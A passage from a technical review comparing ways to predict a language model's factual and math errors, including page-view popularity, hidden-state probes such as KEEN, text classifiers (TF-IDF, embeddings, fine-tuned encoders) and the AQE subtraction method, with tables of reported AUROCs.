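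Lower recall doesn't necessarily mean more errors, however, because a model also loses recall when it leaves a fact out. Precision is closer to correctness, and for GPT-5.4 it rises by only 3.5 points. The prompt may also account for some of the rise in recall, because it set the expected number of facts at 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The lowest tier was also not very obscure, since Giordano and Razniewski excluded entities with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements. Their results show that popularity still affects how much a strong model reports, but they are weaker evidence that popularity predicts wrong answers.

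A model may not have learned a particular fact even about a famous entity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes 557 questions built from Wikidata, many of them about the year in which a university, museum or town was founded. As entities become more prominent, models recognize their names much more reliably, but their knowledge of dates improves only a little. A town's founding year typically appears in one section of its Wikipedia article, while most other mentions of the town concern things like weather, sports or transit. The paper's hypothesis is that a model needs enough mentions of the fact itself to learn it, and a popularity score for the town does not measure those.

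### A probe against page views

In 2024, Gottesman and Geva compared popularity directly with a probe they called KEEN. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. The probe predicted the share of a subject's questions that the model would answer correctly. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. The probe's only input was the model's hidden states at the last token of the name, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model.

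The popularity baseline was the total number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the model's per-subject accuracy.

| Target model | Page views | KEEN | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
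| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The KEEN probe's correlation is roughly double that of page views for every model. But raw page views are a weak baseline, because a few entities have vastly more views than the rest and this kind of correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, with a threshold. KEEN kept its lead for most models and tasks, but the lead almost disappeared when the task was to predict how accurate Vicuna 13B's biographies of people would be. On that task, raw page views had a correlation of 0.37, the thresholded logarithm 0.65 and KEEN 0.66.

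KEEN could also use the type of entity, which page views don't measure. In a more interpretable variant of the probe, words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among those that raised the predicted accuracy. Pythia 12B averaged 35% per subject, but 60% for the football club Aston Villa, whose hidden state scored highly for "Players". Identifying Aston Villa as a football club doesn't require the model's hidden states, so a baseline that combined log page views with the type of entity would probably have closed part of the gap between page views and KEEN.

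A further experiment gives better evidence that KEEN detects something about the model itself. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 16 points, and the score from the unchanged KEEN probe rose by 18. The subject's popularity did not change, so page views could not have predicted the improvement, although an observer who knew about the extra training could have.

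In the same experiment, fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects, often without lowering their KEEN scores. For 85 subjects chosen because their scores had not followed the decline, accuracy fell from 50% to 24% while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still present in the middle layers, and Gottesman and Geva recovered most of the lost accuracy by bypassing later ones. KEEN therefore tracks how much information the model has stored about an entity better than it tracks how accurately the model will answer. It also gives one score per entity, so it can't predict which questions about Napoleon the model will get wrong.

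### Errors about famous people

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide something close to a replication on newer models, but for single facts. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 the same 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong completions into two groups. An associated error comes from a link the model has learned to the subject. For example, a model might answer "Chicago" because the city often appears near Obama's name, although he was born in Honolulu. An unassociated error depends little on the subject, as when a model that has learned almost nothing about a person names a random city.

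To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predicted next word changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

They also divided the subjects into three groups by monthly page views. Llama-3-8B's results for the least and most popular groups were as follows.

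| Subject popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity predicts unassociated errors well, since they become much rarer as subjects become more popular. Associated errors, like correct answers, become more common. They make up 29% of all errors among the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones people ask about most.

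Cheang and colleagues then tested how well page views and three probes could tell correct answers from each kind of error. One probe used the hidden states at the subject's name, much as KEEN does. Another used the strength of attention from the last token to the name, and the third used the hidden state at the last token. These are the AUROCs:

| Predictor | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
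|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, and on Mistral they do better than the probe at the name. The gap is much smaller than in the 2024 comparison. One reason may be that a few enormous page-view counts, which hurt the baseline in 2024, don't affect AUROC.

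Page views predict associated errors no better than guessing. The last-token probe's AUROC is higher by 0.21 on Llama and 0.11 on Mistral, which suggests that the hidden state it reads contains information about these errors that page views do not. Still, the probe's AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 is too low to rely on.

Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 7,381 were unassociated. With this mix, page views alone would have an AUROC of about 0.81, because the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Reporting only this overall value would hide the complete failure of page views to predict associated errors.

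The probes struggle because the model produces associated errors in much the same way as correct answers. In the early layers, it builds a representation of the subject that contains many of its attributes. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers pick out an answer. When the model answers that Obama was born in Chicago, it goes through all these steps but picks the wrong attribute. When it has learned little about the subject, much less information reaches the last token. By layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, the last-token states for correct answers and associated errors have spread out, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group, while those for unassociated errors remain closer together, at about 0.5. A probe can therefore detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, but it has much less evidence of whether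 the recalled information answers the question.

The sorting method exaggerates the resemblance somewhat, because it labels an error as associated only if the error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees part of the result for attention. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and found that these states mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

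Fine-tuning Llama to refuse also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. After training on examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

### Counting the fact instead of the entity

A model can still make errors about a famous subject, so a more specific measure would be how often the training text mentions the subject and the answer together. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) could count this exactly because they trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labeled the entities that each passage mentions, including mentions by nickname or pronoun. For their largest models, accuracy on PopQA followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more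 closely than it followed the page views or passage count of either one.

The models answered at most 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Larger models improved mainly on pairs that appear together in at least 100 passages, which fits the earlier finding that scale helps little with obscure subjects. But frequency only partly predicts which facts a model knows. During training, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts it had seen ten times or fewer and forgot some it had seen more than a thousand times.

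Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared the two measures on six models, using questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by sitelinks and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the true answer. They then calculated each measure's correlation with accuracy while holding the others constant. The advantage of counting shared articles depended on the relation being asked about. On songs, the correlation was 0.21 to 0.39 for shared articles and 0.01 to 0.23 for the song's popularity. On films, the two measures were nearly tied, and the film's popularity was slightly ahead for two of the six models.

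On the basketball questions, the popularity of the player's birthplace was the best predictor of errors for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, probably because models guess. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong answers on these questions were distinct, so it kept naming the same cities. A model that tends to guess big cities is more likely to be right when the player comes from one.

Models don't always err towards the more famous option. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidates. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of the questions on which the models hallucinated.

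Shared mentions and the popularity of the answer cannot serve as text-only baselines because both require the true answer. Ni and colleagues also counted shared mentions between the subject and the model's own answer, which avoids this problem but requires running the model first. That measure correctly classified 79.0% of answers as right or wrong, averaged over models and datasets, compared with 64.5% for the popularity of the subject.

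The 64.5% is less impressive than it looks because Ni and colleagues equalized the numbers of right and wrong answers only when a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%. Llama-3-8B answered about 66% of the film questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as predicting from the film's popularity, which was 66.9% accurate. On basketball questions, predictions from the subject's popularity averaged only 55.0% accuracy.

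If a probe predicts errors better than page views do, its advantage may come from information about how often the training text states the fact, which an outsider can't easily look up. But models trained on similar text will have seen the fact about equally often, so this information is not specific to the target model and may not count as privileged knowledge.

### Questions reduced to names and nouns

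Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy remains when it has little more than the names in a question, rather than measuring popularity. They used software to extract the named entities and noun phrases from each question and listed them in a new sentence beginning "This text discusses". They fed this sentence to the target model and trained a new probe on the hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

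They compared the two probes by how far each scored above guessing:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{stripped}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

A probe that fell from 0.80 to 0.725, for instance, would have kept 75%. Averaged over three models, the results were:

| Dataset | Kind of question | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | Factual | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA | Factual | 75.0% |
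| HotpotQA | Factual, several steps | 73.5% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 75.6% |
| GSM1K | School mathematics | about none |

On the factual questions, the probe keeps more than half of its performance, and usually about three quarters, when the grammar of the question is removed. The result for MATH probably has a different cause, since a word such as "eigenvalue" reveals the topic, which gives some indication of the difficulty. In GSM1K, where the nouns concern everyday things such as savings accounts and the difficulty lies in the calculation, the probe's AUROC without the grammar was about 0.49.

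The test does not isolate popularity. Noun phrases can include words such as "director" or "capital", which reveal the relation as well as the entity. More importantly, the probe still reads the target model's own hidden states. Those states may reflect how famous a name is, or whether this particular model has learned much about it, as KEEN's scores did after fine-tuning. The 75% on TriviaQA is therefore the share that can be recovered from the model's hidden states for the names, and a predictor without access to those states might recover less from the same names. Ashuach and colleagues' main experiments test this more directly, because they use other models to read the questions.

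## Classifiers trained on the text of the question

A text classifier, which is a kind of assessor, takes the whole question as input and learns from correctness labels which wordings predict a right or wrong answer. Nobody has to think of features such as length or page views beforehand. Researchers mostly use weighted word counts, sentence embeddings or fine-tuned encoders, and accuracy tends to increase in that order. A probe that easily beats word counts may only match an encoder.

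### Weighted word counts

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", turns a question into a long list of numbers, one for every word in the training questions. For a word $w$ and a question $q$, the number is

$$\text{tf}(w, q) \times \ln\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where $\text{tf}(w, q)$ is how many times the word occurs in the question, $N$ is the number of training questions, and $n_w$ is how many of them contain the word. With 10,000 training questions, a word that appears in 8,000 of them, such as "the", gets 0.22 per occurrence. A word that appears in only 20, such as "Oscars", gets 6.2. Logistic regression then learns how much each word raises or lowers the estimated chance of a right answer.

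Word counts capture a question's subject and its stock phrases but lose word order. "What is 3 to the power of 9?" and "What is 9 to the power of 3?" have identical counts, although the first calculation is longer. Counting two-word phrases as well recovers some of the order. A worse problem is that the classifier has no weight for words missing from the training questions. If a footballer's name never appeared in training, the classifier can use only the rest of the question.

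Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a linear probe beat TF-IDF in all nine of their mathematics settings, by 0.05 to 0.20 AUROC and by 0.11 on average. The results were closer on programming problems, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TF-IDF was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. Programming problems have long statements, and their vocabulary probably indicates what kind of algorithm they require.

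On the competition math problems that students had also taken, TF-IDF, like the probe, predicted how hard the problems were for the students better than how hard they were for the model. Its rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.74 with the students' difficulty and 0.47 with the success rate of each of two Qwen2.5-Math models. For GPT-OSS-20B, its correlation with the success rate fell from 0.42 at low reasoning effort to 0.25 at high effort, and the probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make success harder to predict from the model's internal state as well as from the question's text.

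### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand, that a separate neural network computes from a text. Developers train this network to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. To predict a language model's errors, a researcher keeps the embedding network fixed and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Logistic regression uses a single weighted sum of the numbers. Gradient-boosted decision trees are more flexible. They add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and can capture interactions between the numbers.

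Embeddings largely solve the problem of words missing from the training questions. The embedding network has processed a vast amount of text, so even if a footballer's name is not in those questions, the network gives it numbers close to those for other footballers. The numbers may even reflect how famous he is.

Embeddings can also lose useful details. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a search system, classifiers predicted which search method suited a query. Counts of short runs of letters worked better than multilingual embeddings, which the paper attributes to embeddings smoothing over differences in wording. This is weak evidence, though, because the best classifier achieved only 2.4% of the possible improvement.

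Embeddings also fail to protect a classifier against misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested predictors of which kind of capability a request calls for, not of whether a model answers correctly. On ordinary requests, word counts were 83.3% accurate, embeddings 84.1% and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B 94.0%. On 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong capability, accuracy fell to 38.6%, 37.3% and 60.5%. The embeddings did no better than word counts on these requests, and the probe did much better than both but still lost about a third of its accuracy.

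In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model would solve a math problem by reasoning step by step. One network used the model's hidden states before it wrote anything, and another used a representation of the prompt from BERT, a widely used 2018 text model. Afzal and colleagues call the BERT classifier a strong baseline, but they appear to have trained only the small network on BERT's 768 output numbers, and not BERT itself, which would make it weaker than a fine-tuned encoder. Each test set had 1,000 problems, half of which the model solved correctly, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

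| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B, BERT | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Mistral 7B, BERT | Mistral 7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe outperforms BERT in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.3 points. With 1,000 problems, the smallest lead, 1.6 points, could easily be due to chance. On average, the probe scores 18.2 points above guessing and BERT scores 13.9 above, so even this modest baseline achieves about three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing.

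### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder such as BERT, DeBERTa or ModernBERT represents each word using the words on both sides of it. Fine-tuning adds an output for the correctness label and adjusts the encoder's weights on the training questions. The fine-tuned classifier can respond to word order, negation and how several conditions interact. It can also keep details that a general-purpose embedding discards, because it is trained to predict errors.

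Encoders are small by current standards, usually well under a billion parameters, and have stored far fewer facts than the models whose errors they predict. Many accept only 512 tokens. They still have enough weights that they can fit chance patterns in a small training set.

The gain from a stronger classifier can be large. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, predicted whether answers by Qwen3.5-9B were right. Their classifiers saw both the question and the model's answer, so the scores are too high for a question-only baseline, but they show how much the choice of classifier matters. TF-IDF with logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.785, TF-IDF with a small neural network 0.790, and a fine-tuned encoder 0.831. A detector that used the target model's internal signals scored 0.839, which was 0.054 above the simplest classifier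 and 0.008 above the encoder. The encoder had no advantage when the target model also had reference passages to consult, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.901 for TF-IDF with logistic regression.

Training an encoder can also fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* fine-tuned DeBERTa on the prompt plus the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The encoder reached an AUROC of 0.770, level with the probe's 0.758 and well above TF-IDF's 0.641. Under a slightly different rule for labeling the answers, the same encoder reached only 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model than DeBERTa, reached only 0.552 under the original labels. The information in the text can't have changed that much, so the low scores probably reflect unstable training on only a few hundred puzzles. One encoder's failure is weak evidence that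 the text can't predict errors, and a study that trains an encoder should report TF-IDF as well.

### Difficulty that shows in the wording

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a small model on a local device decides when to reason at length and when to hand a question to a person. They trained a ModernBERT classifier on the question alone to predict whether Qwen 3.5 4B would answer multiple-choice questions correctly, either directly or after reasoning. The classifier's success varied greatly from one task to another.

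ModernBERT's AUROC, averaged over the two ways of answering, was 0.74 on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a collection of reasoning tasks, and 0.53 on MedQA, which has questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The corresponding scores for a probe on the prefill state were 0.81 and 0.63. However, Alkiek and colleagues had first fine-tuned the target model so that its hidden states would predict its own correctness. This raises the same doubt as P(IK) did about what the training itself taught the model. They also gave results for probes on the original model, from a single training run:

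| Questions | Way of answering | ModernBERT | Probe, original model | Probe, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.639 |
| MedQA | After reasoning | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| MedMCQA | Direct | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.655 |
| MedMCQA | After reasoning | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.659 |
| BBH | Direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.762 |
| BBH | After reasoning | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.855 |

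The probe on the original model beats ModernBERT in every row, but only by 0.02 to 0.07, with an average of 0.04. Fine-tuning the target model raises the average lead to 0.07. The leads of about 0.02 on BBH are weak evidence on their own, because the model got only about 100 to 150 of the 906 test questions wrong.

BBH makes errors easy to predict because it mixes 16 kinds of task. These include tracking three, five or seven objects as people swap them, recommending a film and spotting sarcasm. A classifier that recognizes the task can predict errors from how often the model usually succeeds at it. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 three-object puzzles right and 70 of 100 seven-object puzzles. Pairing each of the 165 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 5,775 pairs. A classifier that only recognizes the number of objects ranks 2,850 pairs correctly, ranks 350 incorrectly and ties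 on the other 2,575. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (2,850 + 1,287.5) / 5,775, or about 0.72, close to what ModernBERT achieved on direct answers.

This shortcut isn't available on MedQA, where nearly every question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, a treatment or the like. A case that depends on an obscure fact can read much like one that depends on a familiar fact. Alkiek and colleagues conclude that difficulty on BBH is visible in the question, while on the medical tasks it depends on whether the model knows the fact. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the contrast, since ModernBERT had 10,178 training questions for MedQA and only 2,188 for BBH.

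The explanation is plausible for the text classifier, but it raises a difficulty for the probe. If errors on MedQA depend on which facts the model has learned, and the prefill state shows whether it has learned them, the probe should do well where ModernBERT fails. But the probe on the original model scores only 0.57 to 0.59 on MedQA, while a probe at the end of the finished answer scores 0.72 for direct answers and 0.81 after reasoning. Most of the information that a probe can read about medical errors seems to arise while the model writes. Chance also limits any predictor here, because the questions are multiple-choice and the model answered at a temperature of 0.6.

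### A larger lead over an encoder

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a prefill probe can clearly beat a fine-tuned encoder. The target model was Qwen3-8B, and the encoder was DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 435 million parameters. One test combined 136,515 questions from two multi-subject exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The other used 97,074 questions from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages in the prompt.

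The paper's main result is a lead of about 14 points for a method that appends special tokens to the prompt and trains extra weights for them. A classifier on the plain prefill state is closer to an ordinary probe. Its AUROC was 0.871 on the mixed questions and 0.810 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.758 and 0.718 for DeBERTa.

The encoder's limited input may explain part of the gap on HotpotQA, where prompts averaged about 1,500 tokens. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues give a limit of 512 tokens for such encoders. If that limit applied to DeBERTa, the model missed about two thirds of a typical prompt. The limit can't explain much of the gap on the mixed questions, which averaged about 300 tokens. DeBERTa also had enough examples, since 80% of the questions were available for training.

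This lead of 0.11 is nearly three times the average in the HARISSA results. A probe with thousands of inputs probably benefits from more training data, and the mixed questions span dozens of subjects in which a model can have particular gaps. But Qwen3-8B is about 18 times the size of DeBERTa. It may represent the difficulty of an exam question better because it has learned more about every subject, without representing anything about its own abilities. Size made some difference even among encoders. The 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa scored 0.743 on the mixed questions and 0.694 on HotpotQA. Using another large language model as the outside predictor would reduce the mismatch between the two models.

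On everyday chat prompts, DeBERTa scored 0.863 and the full method, with the special tokens, scored 0.901, a lead about a third as large as on the mixed questions. The label for these prompts was whether an AI judge gave the reply at least 8 out of 10, and the wording of a request may well reveal whether it is a kind that the model usually handles well enough to get that score.

### Training on trivia, testing on something else

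When the training and test questions come from the same collection, a classifier can exploit any regularity in it, such as the mix of subjects or a writer's habits. Testing on a different kind of question removes many of these regularities, so a predictor that still works there relies on something more general.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran an extensive test of this sort on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained every predictor on TriviaQA. They used 10,000 questions to choose the layer for each probe and split the rest into five parts for training and testing. They compared their difference-of-means probe with two assessors, a logistic regression and a set of gradient-boosted trees. Both assessors used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each question as 3,072 numbers. The AUROCs on TriviaQA itself were as follows.

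| Target model | Logistic regression on embeddings | Boosted trees on embeddings | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.734 |

The logistic regression beats the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six, where the probe leads by 0.067. The boosted trees, the stronger text classifier, beat the probe for all six. On familiar questions, then, a text classifier with good embeddings predicted these models' errors better than a simple probe on their hidden states.

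They then applied the same predictors, without retraining, to five other sets of questions. Cities asks which country a city is in, Notable People asks for a birth year, and Medals asks which country won a given Olympic event. The remaining two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
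| TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Cities | 0.627 | 0.683 | 0.842 |
| Notable People | 0.568 | 0.657 | 0.749 |
| Medals | 0.554 | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.444 | 0.834 |
| GSM8K | 0.544 | 0.575 | 0.557 |

On the three new factual sets, the probe beat the logistic regression in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B on Cities, the probe scored 0.880 and the logistic regression scored 0.672. The scores were closer on Medals, where the probe lost for Qwen, 0.586 to 0.622, and led by only 0.007 for Mistral.

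No predictor did well on GSM8K. The probe ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 and the logistic regression from 0.558 to 0.598. The examples in the prompt gave only the final number, so the models presumably had to solve these problems without writing out the steps. They got only 10.7% to 44.3% right. A probe trained on GSM8K was 65% to 67% accurate, compared with about 50% for the one trained on trivia. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on these problems, but not along the direction that separates right from wrong answers to trivia.

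### Self-knowledge or familiarity

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the text classifier relied on accidental correlations in the wording of the trivia questions, and that the probe detected "a genuine, transferable signal of self-competence" in the target model. The probe's transfer is impressive, but several other explanations also fit the results.

The probe and the text-only baselines use different classifiers as well as different inputs. The probe uses a difference of means on the hidden states, which estimates only two averages and has little room to overfit the training set. Logistic regression on the embeddings can fit 3,072 weights to TriviaQA, and boosted trees are more flexible still. On the same embeddings, the trees scored higher than logistic regression on TriviaQA and lower on every other set except simple arithmetic, where both were worse than guessing. Replacing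 the trees with logistic regression raised the average on Notable People by 0.089, about as much as the probe's remaining lead of 0.092. Testing a difference of means on the embeddings, or logistic regression on the hidden states, would have separated the effect of the classifier from that of the input. The choice of classifier is less likely to explain all of the probe's lead on Cities, which is 0.159.

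The text classifiers were also trained only on trivia. This handicap is clearest on arithmetic, where the questions range from "What is 5 plus 2?" to the product of two three-digit numbers. A person could easily guess which of these a language model is more likely to get wrong, and a rule based on the operation and the number of digits would probably predict errors well. The logistic regression still scored 0.444, because it couldn't learn from TriviaQA that multiplication is hard. This shows that the weights it learned from trivia don't transfer to arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the question lacks the information needed to predict errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on each new dataset, but didn't compare them with text classifiers trained on the same questions.

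Popularity is the most serious rival explanation for the probe's results on Cities and Notable People. Every question in Cities has the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", and every question in Notable People gives a person's name, occupation and country and asks for the year of birth. The subject and phrasing, which were useful clues on trivia, hardly vary, so the questions differ mainly in the name and how famous that person or city is. Among Mistral's correct answers on Notable People, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein and its lowest to the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. A baseline using page views for people and populations for cities might have predicted errors almost as well as the probe, but none was tested.

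The pattern across datasets fits this explanation fairly well. The probe averages 0.842 on Cities, higher than the 0.776 it averages on the trivia it was trained on. A predictor normally does better on unfamiliar questions only if they vary more in whatever it detects, and the 10,000 cities range from national capitals to small towns. On Medals, the names are those of sports and Olympic Games, which vary less in fame, and the probe's lead over the logistic regression shrinks to 0.052. The Medals questions may also be harder to predict, since the model must combine an event with a year.

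One can reply, in defense of self-knowledge, that a real signal should transfer this way. Learning that a model is weak on opera would not help a probe rank questions about cities. But if the probe had found a state that the model enters whenever it recalls a fact successfully, the same direction should work for cities, birth years and medals, and it does. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a direction that worked reasonably well on other datasets, and 2,560 gave one as good as the full set, so the probe can hardly have memorized a list of topics. The 70-billion-parameter model, which should have the best self-assessment if any model does, also had directions that transferred well between the largest number of datasets.

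The reply is strong evidence against the idea that the probe learned topics, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it learned familiarity, because a sense that a name is well known would also transfer across subjects. Familiarity might even extend to arithmetic, since small numbers are more common in text than large ones, and it would be of little use on GSM8K, where the names and objects are all ordinary. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, the directions were mostly unrelated, and they concede that some probably capture dataset-specific cues. The directions for Cities and Notable People were among the few that resembled each other and the TriviaQA direction, and these are also the datasets in which little besides the name varies.

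Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as wrong, and these questions had the lowest probe scores. Part of the transfer may therefore come from detecting that a model is about to refuse. Removing those questions would show how much of the transfer remains.

Familiarity with a name can depend on the model, since two models may have learned different amounts about the same minor politician. A probe that detected this difference would be measuring something that page views cannot. To separate this effect from ordinary fame, researchers could train text classifiers directly on Cities and Notable People, with popularity as one of the inputs, and compare them with the probe on people or cities of similar prominence.

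## Subtracting the question's share from a probe's accuracy

The gap between a probe's score and a text classifier's can be read as the part of the probe's score that comes from the model itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) turn this reading into a method in *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They train one classifier on the target model's hidden states and an identical one on a small outside network's embeddings of the same questions. They call the second classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) and subtract it from the probe's score. The difference is their estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

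### Two kinds of information in one vector

Seo and colleagues treat a hidden state $s$ as a combination of two parts, $s \approx s_Q \oplus s_M$, which they define so that they do not overlap. The question-side part, $s_Q$, includes the question's subject and format. The model-side part, $s_M$, includes whether the model has learned the fact and how confident it is. This split is similar to the one Ashuach and colleagues make between public and private parts.

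In SelfAware, an existing test of self-knowledge, models must separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label for that question is "unanswerable" no matter how much the model knows about mountains. Seo and colleagues argue that the test therefore measures reading comprehension.

Their own procedure begins with an ordinary probe, in this case a small three-layer neural network that reads the hidden state at the point where the answer begins. They then train a new copy of the same network on question embeddings from sBERT, an embedding network with only 22.7 million parameters. Finally, they subtract:

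$$A(\phi(s_M)) \approx A(\phi(s)) - A(\phi'(s')).$$

Here $A$ is the score, $\phi$ is the probe, $s'$ is the sBERT embedding and $\phi'$ is the classifier trained on it. The last term is the AQE. The score is usually AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

sBERT has to meet two conditions for this to work. It must capture the subject and format of a question about as well as the target model does, or part of the question's share will stay in the remainder. It must also know very little, so that it can't recognize which facts are familiar. Seo and colleagues assume both, the first because subject and format are simple properties and the second because sBERT is so small.

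### Three ways to predict errors without knowing anything

Some datasets have incomplete answer keys. One question in ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". He also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but is marked wrong. If this happens often, a classifier can learn to predict "wrong" whenever a question is about someone's field of work. That prediction will be accurate on ParaRel but useless on a dataset with better answer keys. Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowd workers, largely avoids the problem because its questions include enough detail that only one answer fits.

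A question's topic also helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, as it did in Kazei's study. LLaMA-3-8B's success rates on ParaRel differ sharply between kinds of fact. Seo and colleagues point out that someone who knows little history may still know about Abraham Lincoln and be aware of it, but a classifier that relies on topic would predict failure on questions about Lincoln too.

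The format of a question also helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 72.8% of yes-or-no questions, 55.1% of questions whose answer is a named entity, and 40.1% of those whose answer is a number. HotpotQA, used here without its supporting passages, includes comparison questions that offer two options or ask for a yes or no.

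Seo and colleagues list other shortcuts, including questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and doubt that anyone could find them all by hand. AQE is meant to measure their combined effect without identifying each one. For LLaMA-3-8B, AQE was 82.6 on ParaRel and between 66.7 and 70.1 on five other datasets. A network with almost no knowledge could therefore predict many of the model's errors.

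### ParaRel with familiar and unfamiliar subjects

ParaRel has the highest AQE of the six and shows the effect of the subtraction most clearly. When the test questions covered the same kinds of fact as the training questions, the probe on LLaMA-3-8B scored 88.76. Subtracting the text-only sBERT classifier's score of 82.61 leaves 6.15 points. The probe scored 38.76 points above guessing and sBERT scored 32.61 above, so sBERT achieved 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing.

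ParaRel divides its 31 kinds of fact into 15 for training and 16 for testing on kinds not seen in training. On the unseen kinds, the probe's score fell to 70.34 and sBERT's to 57.55, and the difference between them grew to 12.79.

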